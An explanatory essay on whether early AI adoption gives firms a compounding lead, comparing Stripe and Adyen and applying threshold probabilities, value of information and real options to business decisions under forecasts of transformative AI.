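A head start can be valuable even if it doesn't compound. Suppose AI lowers a firm's costs by 10% a year from the day it adopts, and a rival adopts two years later. Once both are using AI, the leader's costs will stay 19% below the rival's. If AI lowered costs by 30% a year, the same two-year delay would leave the leader with less than half the rival's costs. Faster progress in AI therefore widens the cost gap that any delay creates, even if being ahead doesn't help a firm improve.

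A lead compounds only if being ahead makes the leader improve faster. The leader might reinvest higher profits, attract better staff, or learn from data that its rivals don't have.

Economists have studied whether leading firms are pulling ahead by measuring productivity dispersion, the gap in output per worker or per unit of input between the best firms in an industry and the rest. In *The best versus the rest*, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019) found that the gap between the world's most productive firms and all others widened throughout the 2000s. Differences in equipment per worker or in the prices firms could charge did not explain it. The gap grew most in information and communication services, which suggested to them that winners were taking most of the market. They also found that firms below the top were catching up more slowly than before.

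This is good evidence that large gaps can last for years, as they did well before generative AI. It is weaker evidence that an early lead compounds. The top group is whichever firms are most productive at the time, so its average can rise even if its members change. The widening gap also has several possible causes. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), an earlier version of the paper written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggested that laggards found it increasingly costly to move from an economy based on production to one based on ideas, or that barriers were keeping new competitors out.

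David Autor and his colleagues offered a related explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). Using US data from 1982 to 2012, they found that sales had become more concentrated in the largest firms across most of the economy. They argued that when customers can compare sellers more easily, or when technology changes, a small advantage in cost or quality can bring a firm far more sales, so more business goes to the most productive firms. These firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on labour, so labour's share of income falls even if the typical firm changes very little.

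Stripe believes competitive markets are a "sorting machine" that now picks winners and losers faster, according to *Stripe's 2025 annual letter* (2026), a reading of its February 2026 letter on its podcast, Cheeky Pint. The most profitable third of listed US companies accounts for two-thirds of total stock market value, the highest share since the data began in 1963. Online retail sales grew 30% over three years after inflation, while sales in physical shops grew 5%. Delta and United earned nearly all the profits of US airlines in 2025.

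AI is not an obvious cause of any of these examples of unequal growth. Online shops were outgrowing physical ones long before chatbots existed. Firms can also get very different results in the same economy. American Airlines earned very little of the industry's profit, although it flies similar aircraft, burns the same fuel and recruits pilots from the same labour market as Delta and United.

Faster sorting may even be evidence against the idea that early advantages compound. According to the letter, it used to take decades to displace a household name. If that now happens sooner, being ahead gives less protection than it once did.

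The same is true of Stripe's evidence on new businesses. Businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 grew about 50% faster than those that joined in 2024, and twice as many reached $10 million in annual recurring revenue within three months of launch. Kahn reports that the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage. The newest businesses are doing best, whereas the older groups should have been hard to beat if early advantages were decisive.

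These figures also don't apply to businesses in general. In a letter reprinted in Lex's *The Robot that ate the GDP of the Internet*, Stripe admits that its customers outgrow the economy partly because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. More companies joined Stripe in 2025 than ever before, so the number of very fast starters would have risen even if each company's odds had stayed the same. Estrada (2026) notes in *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?* that the figures do not establish how much of the improvement AI caused.

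### Whether firms that fall behind can catch up

A firm that starts late can buy much of what the leader has. On 1 December, Amazon released an AI model, Ergo, with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

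Whether the cheaper model is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the better model costs $1 a task and the cheaper one 10 cents. Over 100 tasks, the cheaper model saves $90 but fails 20 more times, so it is the better choice if a failure costs less than $4.50 to find and fix. That might easily be true for a firm that writes simple reports, but not for one that writes control software for a glass furnace.

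Leaders also tend to rent their AI from suppliers who will rent it to anyone. OpenRouter, which Stripe agreed to buy in August, lets software developers send work to all the major models through one service. A two-year head start in using AI does not give a firm access to a better model than its rival can get today.

Coding agents make some other advantages easier to copy. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing itself. If customers can copy a software company's product, its competitors presumably can too.

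Copying the way a firm works is much harder. The bottle maker could subscribe to a model in a day, but it might need years to record what its furnace operators know, reorganise purchasing and decide which results a person must check. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, says that companies are increasingly limited by how much change they can absorb. That would explain why small organisations have not increased their use of agents even though the tools are for sale. But their slowness so far doesn't show that they can't catch up.

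Competition passes leaders' gains on to customers. This is often given as another reason why leaders will not end up with all the gains, but it helps a laggard less than one might think. Suppose two bottle makers each charge $100 for a batch of bottles that costs $90 to make, and one uses AI to cut its cost to $84.

| Situation | Leader's profit | Laggard's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before either adopts AI | $10 | $10 |
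| Leader adopts, price stays at $100 | $16 | $10 |
| Leader adopts, price falls to $94 | $10 | $4 |
| Both adopt, price stays at $94 | $10 | $10 |

If the price falls to $94, breweries get the whole gain. The leader earns no more than before, so it has no extra profit to reinvest and its lead is less likely to compound. But the laggard loses more than half its profit. It can recover by adopting AI later if it survives on a profit of $4 a batch until then.

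The share of the gain that customers receive seems to depend on the industry. According to slides by Dan Andrews published by Brookings (2016), the most productive firms in services had been raising their prices relative to their costs, but those in manufacturing had not. That suggests competition had made manufacturers share their gains, although the data predate generative AI. According to the OECD paper, the productivity gap also widened much more in sectors where governments had done least to open markets to competition.

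Firms that fall behind can sometimes catch up, but they may be unable to where a licence, a network of users or a long contract protects the leader. Elsewhere, the danger is that a firm will run out of money before it has finished changing.

### Stripe and Adyen

Stripe and its Dutch rival Adyen offer a good test because both process payments and, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen*, they handled similar volumes from 2018 to 2024. In the first half of 2026, Stripe's net revenue grew 41%, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Adyen's grew 21% after adjusting for exchange rates.

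If both companies started from equal revenue and kept growing at those rates, Stripe would be twice Adyen's size after about four and a half years. Very few firms would be unhappy in Adyen's position, though. Its revenue would double every 3.6 years, and Adyen (2026) reported a half-year profit margin of 49% before interest, tax and depreciation.

MBI Deep Dives argued that Stripe's and Adyen's growth rates moved further apart in 2026, but it compared payment volumes for 2025 and net revenue for 2026. Businesses on Stripe processed $1.4 trillion in 2024, up 38%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Stripe's Annual Letter* (2025), and Stripe reported $1.9 trillion for 2025, up 34%. Adyen's volume grew 5% in the first half of 2025, or 23% by its own calculation if one very large customer is excluded. Its net revenue grew 21% at constant exchange rates in the first half of both 2025 and 2026,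 so its growth was steady.

MBI Deep Dives gives several reasons for the difference. The most important is probably that Stripe has far more AI companies and start-ups as customers. It handles their payments from the beginning, so its revenue rises as soon as theirs does, whereas Adyen mainly serves established companies whose sales grow more slowly.

Stripe told investors that the share of its revenue from AI and crypto companies was more than doubling each year, but it did not give the share. We can still work out how large it would have to be. If a group's share of revenue doubles while total revenue grows 41%, revenue from that group grows 182%. The rest of Stripe's business would then have grown as follows:

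| AI and crypto share a year earlier | Share in the first half of 2026 | Growth in the rest of Stripe's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 38% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 12.4% | 24.8% | 21% |

If the share exactly doubled, these customers would have to supply about a quarter of Stripe's revenue to explain the whole difference from Adyen. If they supplied 10%, most of the difference would have to come from elsewhere. Some of that remainder could still be due to AI, because a business started with the help of AI, such as a bakery's online shop, is not necessarily an AI company. But the group also includes crypto companies, which Stripe might have gained without AI.

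Acquisitions raised Stripe's growth by an unknown amount. Stripe bought Privy, which makes digital wallets, in July 2025, and Metronome, which handles usage-based billing, around the start of 2026. Neither was part of Stripe in the first half of 2025, so any revenue they brought in during the first half of 2026 counts as growth. Stripe's acquisition of OpenRouter came too late to affect the figure. Adyen completed two acquisitions just after the half year ended, so its 21% includes nothing from them. According to PYMNTS's *Adyen Ties Loyalty to Payments as In-Person Volume Climbs 28%*, Adyen expects them to add about one percentage point to its growth for 2026. If Stripe's acquisitions had a similar effect, they would explain very little of the 20-point difference, but Stripe is private, so outsiders cannot check.

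Tariffs hurt Adyen in 2025, but they are a poor explanation for 2026. PYMNTS's *Adyen Says Embedded Finance Helps Businesses Deal With Macro Challenges* reported slower volume from Asian companies that sell into the United States, and Adyen's *H1 2025 Shareholder letter* (2025) acknowledged an effect on revenue. If tariffs had reduced revenue in 2025 and then stopped mattering, growth in 2026 should have looked unusually strong against that lower base, but it stayed at 21%. Tariffs could explain the difference only if the damage was still getting worse.

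AI customers probably account for a substantial part of Stripe's faster growth, though nobody outside the company can say whether it is a third or nearly all. Even if it is nearly all, Stripe benefited mainly because of who its customers already were. The comparison is much weaker evidence of whether a company gains by using AI itself.

Adyen has since pursued the same customers. It won OpenAI as a client and launched a product for purchases made by AI agents. It also made its first acquisitions in 20 years, according to Lo Nostro and Marchandon's *Adyen raises revenue forecast on acquisition boost, shares soar*. One of them, Orb, does much the same job as Stripe's Metronome. Adyen said in October that it might hire as many as 1,100 engineers and sales staff during the year, according to PYMNTS's *Adyen Adds 1,100 Tech and Sales Hires to Capture Growth Opportunities* (2026).

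This is strong evidence against separate economies. OpenAI can use both Stripe and Adyen, and Adyen did not have to become an AI company to win OpenAI's business. Stripe's customers are also mixed. It serves 88% of the companies on Forbes' list of 50 leading AI firms and 90% of those in the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

Catching up may still be expensive. Stripe was worth $159 billion in February, up from $91.5 billion a year earlier, while Adyen lost more than a third of its market value in the year to August and was worth about $40 billion. Axios reported that Stripe paid more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, mostly in its own shares. That is about 5% of Stripe's February valuation, but it would have been a fifth of Adyen's. A high share price lets the leader buy its next advantage while its owners give up a smaller stake, which is one way an early lead can compound as long as investors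 stay enthusiastic.

The two companies may also need different strategies. Adyen typically handles less than 20% of a merchant's payments in the third to seventh years of the relationship, and more than 40% after a decade. Waiting that long makes sense with H&M or eBay, which will probably still exist in ten years. It is much riskier with a start-up, which may have failed, been bought or changed its business by then. Stripe earns money from young companies straight away, so it can withstand losing many of them. Two competitors selling almost the same service therefore already face somewhat different conditions.

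### Costs that every firm shares

The memory chip shortage of 2026 shows that AI companies do not trade in a separate economy, because their demand raises costs for everyone else. Chipmakers could not produce enough memory for both AI data centres and ordinary devices. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and advance orders for AI take up about half of the available capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

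Together, these forecasts imply that people will spend about 11% more on smartphones in total but buy 14% fewer. Makers of cheap phones will suffer most. IDC expects the industry to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. A $30 increase in the cost of memory adds 20% to the cost of a phone that takes $150 to make, but only 3% to the cost of one that takes $1,000. A company could lose most of its market because of AI even if neither it nor any of its competitors had ever used AI.

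Data-centre customers also pay more. Adyen said in August that it was bringing forward spending from 2027 to secure computing and storage and lock in prices while supplies were short. It expected capital spending of about 7% of net revenue in 2026, up from 5% in the first half.

Buying memory early was sensible for Adyen, which will need to store payment records whatever happens to the price. It could be disastrous for a maker of cheap phones. If that company bought a year's supply at today's prices and customers then refused to pay $200 for a $150 phone, it would be left with expensive chips it couldn't use profitably, and could go bankrupt. Both firms buy in the same market, so it is implausible that they live in separate economies, but the same prices affect them differently.

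Wages connect firms in a similar way. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs estimates that the kinds of construction most exposed to data centres have added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than they would have by following the general trend in construction. In November 2026, US employers as a whole cut 6,000 jobs, but specialist contractors for non-residential buildings added 8,800. An electrician who can wire a data centre can also maintain a glass factory, so the bottle maker may have to match what a data-centre builder pays. If AI put many clerks out of work, firms that still needed clerks could hire them for less.

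AI companies also depend on ordinary firms for much of their revenue. In the McKinsey survey, 28% of respondents said their organisations were spending more than a tenth of their technology budget on AI, and one in five said running costs had already limited their use of it. If the rest of the economy went into a deep recession, many AI companies would lose customers.

A singularity might weaken some of these connections. If AI companies needed hardly any workers, their success would have less effect on the wages other firms pay. If their machines could make most of what the companies needed, they would buy less from other firms. But they would still need electricity, land and raw materials, probably in far greater quantities than now, and this demand would raise prices for everyone else until supply caught up.

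The bottle maker is exposed to this even if it never uses AI, because its furnaces run day and night and it would have to borrow to build its new plant. As Furman suggested, the AI boom may have raised electricity prices and interest rates, though the evidence on interest rates is mixed. If the company borrowed $100 million for the plant, an interest rate one percentage point higher would add about $1 million to its interest bill in the first year, enough to cancel the AI gain that would have put it among McKinsey's high performers.

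## When a forecast should change a decision

A forecast of the singularity can guide a business decision only if believing it changes which option is best. If a bottle maker's board would replace its delivery vans whether or not it expected superhuman AI in 2029, the forecast is irrelevant to that decision, however accurate it is. The board can approve a budget without first settling when the singularity will come, because it only has to choose between particular options.

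Meteorologists have long distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) defined quality as how well a forecast matches what happens, and value as how much people gain by using it to make decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing what people decide. For example, someone who always carries an umbrella gains nothing from even a perfect forecast of rain.

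### The threshold probability

Suppose the bottle maker wants to automate inspection on a production line that has ten years left to run. It can buy a system for $10 million that saves $2 million a year. Or it can sign a contract that costs nothing up front, saves $0.6 million a year and lets the company cancel at any time. A technological shift, such as the arrival of packaging cheaper than glass, would close the line and end both savings. Ignoring interest, the options would bring in these amounts, in millions of dollars:

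| What happens | System | Contract | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift within ten years | 10 | 6 | System, by 4 |
| Shift after year 3 | −4 | 1.8 | Contract, by 5.8 |
| Shift after year 7 | 4 | 4.2 | Contract, by 0.2 |

Suppose the only possibilities are a shift after year 3, with probability p, and no shift at all. Compared with the system, the contract gains $5.8 million if the shift comes and loses $4 million if it doesn't. The two are equally good when

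p × 5.8 = (1 − p) × 4

which gives p = 4/(4 + 5.8), or 41%. This is the threshold probability, the probability of an event at which the better of two choices changes. The board should sign the contract if it thinks the shift is more than 41% likely and buy the system if it thinks the shift is less likely than that. If the shift would come after year 7 instead, the contract gains only $0.2 million, so the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 0.2), or 95%.

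Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* explains the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat if the disease is more likely than the threshold. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the formula as

threshold = 1/(1 + B/H)

where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the bottle maker, the contract is the treatment, B is 5.8 and H is 4. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat at any probability above 10%.

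A board can ignore disagreements between estimates that fall on the same side of the threshold. If one director thinks the year-3 shift is 10% likely and another thinks it is 35% likely, both should vote for the system.

### What the forecast has to get right

Real forecasts spread their probability over many dates. The board can handle that easily here, because the system saves $1.4 million more than the contract in every year the line runs. It makes up for its price after 10/1.4, or about 7.1, years. So the only number the board needs from the forecast is the average number of years, out of the ten, that the line will run before a shift. If that average is above 7.1, the board should buy the system.

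A shift after year 8 would not change the decision even if it were certain. A chance below 29% of a shift within ten years would not change it either, because the system would still be the better choice even assuming any shift would come on the first day.

Serious forecasters disagree by enough to affect business decisions. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by Toby Ord, gives his own estimates and Daniel Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of the current US presidential term, in January 2029. He put 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after and 24% on later dates. Ord forecast a slightly different event, AI that could take over the world and was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His middle estimate was 2038, with about a one-in-five chance in the next five years.

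Suppose the bottle maker installs its system in January 2027, and the shift happens as soon as the AI arrives. The line would then have about 5.1 more years on average under Kokotajlo's probabilities, and about 7.7 under Ord's. The board should sign the contract if it accepts Kokotajlo's forecast and buy the system if it accepts Ord's.

But cheaper packaging would arrive some time after the AI, because someone would have to invent it, build factories and persuade breweries to switch. If that took three years, the average under Kokotajlo's probabilities would rise to about 7.3, and the system would be the slightly better choice under both forecasts. Kokotajlo has moved his dates earlier since March, which could easily reverse that result, and a longer delay could reverse it again. The delay between progress in AI and the loss of the company's market therefore matters to the board as much as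 the date of the AI, although AI forecasters argue mostly about the date.

The board also needs to know what the shift would make worthless. If the shift only put the contract's supplier out of business, the system would be the better choice however likely the shift was. The system would also be better if the company could resell it for $7 million after three years, even if the shift came then.

Much of the debate about the singularity doesn't affect this decision. Once the line has closed, the board has no reason to care whether AI is twice as clever as people or a million times, whether growth is exponential or heading for infinity, or whether the event counts as a singularity.

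### What better information is worth

At a 30% chance of the year-3 shift, the system is worth $5.8 million on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4) and the contract $4.74 million, so the board should buy the system. If the board knew in advance whether the shift was coming, it would sign the contract when it was and buy the system otherwise, which would be worth $7.54 million on average. That is $1.74 million more than buying the system without knowing, so the board should pay no more than $1.74 million for any forecast it would use only for this decision.

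The whole $1.74 million comes from the 30% of cases in which the information changes the choice and saves $5.8 million. If the shift were only 5% likely, the information would be worth $0.29 million. It is worth most, about $2.4 million, when the probability is at the threshold and the board has no reason to prefer either option.

*The Efficient Use of an Imperfect Forecast* applies this reasoning to forecasts that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a consultant is right 80% of the time, whether or not a shift is coming. Her warning would raise the board's estimate of the chance of a shift from 30% to 63%, well above the threshold, so the board would sign the contract. Allowing for false alarms and missed shifts, her advice is worth about $0.83 million.

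A consultant who is right 60% of the time knows something about the future, but his forecast is worth nothing to the board in this decision. His warning would raise the estimate only to 39%, so the board would buy the system whatever he said.

### When to wait

So far the board has had to choose today, but often it can wait. A real option is the ability to invest, expand, wait or withdraw later, and it has a value of its own when the future is uncertain. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote the standard textbook on the subject in 1994.

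*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building it now seems to bring a profit of $300.

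If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. The ability to wait is therefore worth $86. The firm gives up the first year's $100 but keeps its $800 for another year, so the delay costs about $27. In return, it avoids spending $800 on a factory that would be worth $550 if the price fell. Avoiding that loss is worth about $114 on average.

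The usual rule is to invest whenever expected income exceeds the cost. It goes wrong here because the firm cannot get its money back. Pindyck notes that a steel plant can only make steel. Its owner could sell it to another steel company, but that company won't pay much if demand for steel has collapsed. The same is true of the bottle maker's plant.

According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that new information will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by how bad the mistake would be. Only the possibility of bad news is a reason to wait, because if the news is good, investing early will still have been the right choice.

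Bernanke's rule also shows when waiting is not worthwhile. Suppose the bottle maker signs the contract for now and plans to buy the system later if it learns that no shift is coming. At a 30% chance of the year-3 shift, knowing whether it will happen is worth $1.74 million. Each year of waiting gives up $1.4 million of extra savings if there is no shift, which is an average loss of $0.98 million at a 70% chance. Waiting therefore gains $0.76 million if the board learns the answer in one year but loses $0.22 million if it takes two. The board should wait only if it expects to learn the answer within about 21 months.

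Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon. This argues strongly against waiting for experts to agree about the singularity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that their disagreement may last until events settle it, and Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away before transformative AI arrives. The bottle maker would do better to wait for something specific that will happen soon, such as the results of a brewery's trial of a new packaging material.

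### When waiting forfeits a position

A firm that waits may lose its chance to invest. Pindyck mentions a market big enough for only one firm, and a patent or mining lease about to expire. In such cases the firm can invest only now or never, so the ordinary comparison of income and cost is correct again.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel studied a project whose value rises and falls unpredictably over time, and asked how valuable it must become before a firm should build it. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) reports that the answer can be twice what the project costs, even under reasonable assumptions. Using the formula in Pindyck's version of their model, with interest at 4%, the project's value has to reach these multiples of its cost:

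| Share of the project's value lost by waiting a year | Value typically varies by 20% a year | Value typically varies by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

More uncertainty makes it worth waiting for a better project, but a higher cost of delay quickly offsets this. If a rival is about to sign long contracts with all the nearby breweries, a bottle maker could lose a fifth of its planned plant's value by waiting a year, so it should build now even if the expected profit is fairly small.

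Faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay buying it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install a system now, wait a year, or pay for a small trial. A system installed now benefits from only part of the next year's improvement in AI, because upgrading it means redesigning much of it. If that part is small, the prospect of much better AI makes waiting more attractive relative to installing now, even though AI itself has become more valuable.

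A trial is worth paying for if what the firm learns will still be useful with next year's models. In one of Tewari's cases, where the installed system captures a fifth of later improvement, a trial is worth 0.117 (in arbitrary units), waiting is worth 0.014 and installing now is worth −0.098. If the system captures four-fifths instead, installing now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari, who invests in AI companies, made up these values to illustrate how the choice works, so they don't show what a typical firm should do. His main model also leaves out competition, and when he adds it as a cost of delay, firms install sooner.

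Anthropic faced this choice on a very large scale. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" had about an even chance of arriving within one to three years, and he was at least 95% sure it would arrive within ten. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was not buying far more computing power.

Amodei replied that data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic had to commit before it knew its revenue. Revenue had been growing tenfold every year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and took in only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive, but thought the revenue could take another year or two to follow, or conceivably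 five.

Expecting a singularity soon is consistent with refusing to risk the company on a specific date. If bankruptcy would cost Anthropic's owners four times as much as they would gain from having enough computing power, they should buy it based on the fast forecast only if they are more than 80% sure that forecast is right. Amodei gave it only a 50% chance.

His caution turned out to be expensive. In May, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage had grown 80-fold on an annualized basis. (They roughly tripled in the quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year would give 81-fold growth.) Anthropic ran short of computing power and imposed stricter usage limits, and some customers said they were cancelling. It then rented an entire data centre that Elon Musk's xAI had built,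 a deal that one analyst thought would bring Musk's company $3–4 billion a year.

This does not show that Amodei chose badly. Anthropic paid a competitor and annoyed its customers, but it survived, whereas the opposite mistake could have destroyed it. It also recovered much of what it had lost by waiting, because someone else had spare capacity to rent. Patel's strongest objection, that a competitor might buy the computing power first, would be a much better reason to hurry if there were nothing left to rent.

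### Small chances of enormous losses

As the loss a precaution would prevent (B in the threshold formula) grows, the probability needed to justify the precaution falls towards zero. A precaution that costs $100,000 and would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth taking at any probability above one in 10,000. This reasoning supports buying fire insurance, but it also seems to let a forecaster justify any precaution by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

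This argument applies less to a business, because its owners cannot lose more than the business is worth. If the bottle maker is worth $200 million, a $2 million precaution is worth taking only if it has at least a 1% chance of saving the company, however terrible the disaster would be for everyone else.

That 1% is the chance that the disaster happens and the precaution saves the company, which can be far lower than the chance of the disaster alone. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a singularity that would ruin the company, and the precaution would save it in only one such case out of 50. The chance that the precaution helps is then 0.4%, below 1%, so the board should not pay for it. People who warn about the singularity usually estimate only the chance of disaster, so the board has to estimate for itself how likely the precaution is to work.

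People can cite very unlikely disasters both for and against the same investment. One director may argue that the company will be wiped out unless it spends $50 million on AI, and another that the spending will leave it unable to survive a recession. If nobody can tell which of these disasters is more likely, their size gives the board no reason to prefer either option.

When a possible gain is enormous but unlikely, whether to bet on it also depends on how much the company can afford to lose. A $50 million bet with a 1% chance of winning $10 billion pays $100 million on average, but a company worth $60 million that makes this bet will almost certainly lose most of what it has. An investor who can afford a hundred such bets has a 63% chance of winning at least one.

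None of this justifies dismissing the singularity as too unlikely to consider. Ord compares a government minister who ignores short timelines with the mayor of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely, since a 20% chance isn't tiny and an evacuation plan costs little.

### Pensions and long training

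Some decisions are worthwhile only if the singularity does not come, or comes late. The best-known example is saving for retirement, which Musk advises against. The threshold formula can be used to test his advice.

Suppose a woman of 35 can spend $10,000 now or save it for 30 years at 4% a year after inflation. If she saves it, she will have about $32,400 at 65. If a singularity would make her savings pointless, she should spend the money now only if she thinks one is more than 69% likely by then. This assumes a dollar is worth the same to her at both ages. If she would otherwise be poor in old age, each dollar might be worth twice as much to her then, and the threshold would rise to 85%.

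Musk's advice is right only if she dies or if everyone becomes rich whether or not they saved. That is less likely than a singularity of some kind, so a forecast above 69% for a singularity by 2056, which some forecasters might well give, isn't enough to justify following it. If income shifted from workers to the owners of machines instead, her savings might be all she had to live on. Saving also lets her change her mind and spend the money at 50, while if she doesn't save, she can't go back and earn 15 years of interest.

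Long training is a harder case because someone who stops partway can't sell the part they've completed. Ord considers a similar problem with writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, he estimates that the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

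The 80% figure is too high for most training, because a qualification pays off over a whole career. A one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years is about 4.4% a year. If that risk stayed constant and the AI made the qualification worthless, someone who trained for five years would get an average of about 13 years' benefit from a 30-year career, or 43% of the full value. That could still be worth it for a doctor whose pay would triple, but not for someone who expected a small raise.

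The bottle maker faces the same question when it considers paying for an engineer's doctorate. A course that teaches something useful every year is much safer than one that is useful only at the end, because an engineer who leaves early will still have learned something useful.

### Planning for worlds where choices matter

Some people conclude, with good reason, that they should plan mainly for the futures in which their choices still make a difference. When a board compares two options, it should multiply the probability of each future by the difference between the options in that future, then add up the results. A future in which AI leaves the company's owners equally well off under either option adds zero to the comparison, however likely it is.

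A board that thinks there is a 40% chance of human extinction by 2035 can therefore choose a pension provider by considering only the other 60%. It cannot do the same with the inspection system, because although the shift would close the production line whatever the board decided, the owners would be $5.8 million better off if the company had signed the contract. People often confuse being unable to prevent an event with being unable to affect their losses from it.

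Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the impact a strategy would have if AI arrived at a particular time. It discusses people trying to make the arrival of advanced AI go well, many of whom focus on early dates because few others are working on the problem yet and the danger may be greatest if AI comes soon. But later dates give them more time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem.

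The note's conclusions depend on what a person has to offer. It tentatively finds that people have the most leverage over preventing an AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. Within that range, people who can start work immediately have more leverage if automation comes early, and funders have more if it comes late, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a hurry. Leverage for improving the future in other ways is probably highest if automation takes more than ten years. A business could reach similarly mixed conclusions. The bottle maker's managers might be able to rewrite its supply contracts within months, whereas building a plant that can make other products would take years.

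A company still has to multiply a choice's leverage in each future by the probability of that future. For example, a choice might gain the company $5 million in a future that is 10% likely, lose it $1 million in one that is 60% likely, and have no effect otherwise. The choice matters five times as much in the less likely future, but it loses $100,000 on average.

The main argument against planning this way is that leverage is even harder to estimate than dates, so people can easily convince themselves that their choices matter most in whichever future they prefer. A plant manager with 30 years' experience in glass has an obvious reason to focus on futures in which people still want glass. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord warned that broad uncertainty does not justify choosing the most convenient timeline.

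A series of sensible decisions can also add up to a dangerous one. At a 30% chance of the year-3 shift, the board is right to buy one inspection system. If it buys one for each of five production lines, the shift would make all five fail at once, so the company would have a 30% chance of losing $20 million. If that loss would bankrupt the company, the board should not buy all five, even though each purchase passes the test by itself.

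## Forecasts that influence what they predict

Chipmakers, power companies and lenders read forecasts of AI, and what they do next affects how fast AI improves. The bottle maker's board has so far treated these forecasts like weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it leads people to act in ways that help it come true, and self-defeating if it leads them to act in ways that prevent it.

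Suppose a new generation of computer chips needs ten suppliers to each have a different machine or material ready in the same year. Each must spend $40 million, and will earn $100 million if the chip appears on time and nothing if it doesn't. A supplier should go ahead if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other nine will all be ready. If it gives each of them an 80% chance, the chance for all nine is only 13%, so it doesn't invest. The others reason the same way, so the chip isn't made. If a trusted forecast of the chip's date leads every supplier to give each of the others a 98% chance instead, the chance for all nine rises to 83%, and everyone invests.

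A supplier can act on a forecast without finding it convincing, as long as it expects other suppliers to act on it. Customers and investors can act on it for the same reason. A software company will write programs for a faster chip if it expects the chip to be on sale, and a bank will lend money for the chip factory if it expects software companies to create demand.

Forecasts of shortages tend to prevent the shortages they predict. If a trade magazine predicts that bottles will be scarce in 2029 and five companies each build a plant to profit from the shortage, there will be too many bottles.

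### The semiconductor roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. His prediction became known as Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes it as a simple observation that turned into a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies worked hard to keep it going for fear of falling behind their competitors.

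A maker of lenses or chemicals can't work out what to have ready, or when, from fear of competitors alone. In 1993 members of the US chip industry's trade association produced a technology roadmap to address this problem, and chipmakers from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined them. Nearly every big chipmaker took part, including Intel, IBM and Samsung.

The roadmap covered about the next fifteen years. Its tables gave yearly targets for technical requirements, such as the size of the smallest feature a machine had to print. Colours showed whether manufacturers already had a way to meet each target, knew of one, or knew of none. A chemicals company could look up what its product would have to do in three years and start work without seeing its customers' secret plans. The roadmap's successor has the same purpose. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) projects a 22% gain in performance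 per generation, over seven generations from 2015 to 2030, and warns suppliers about specific obstacles, such as the rise in electrical resistance as wires get thinner.

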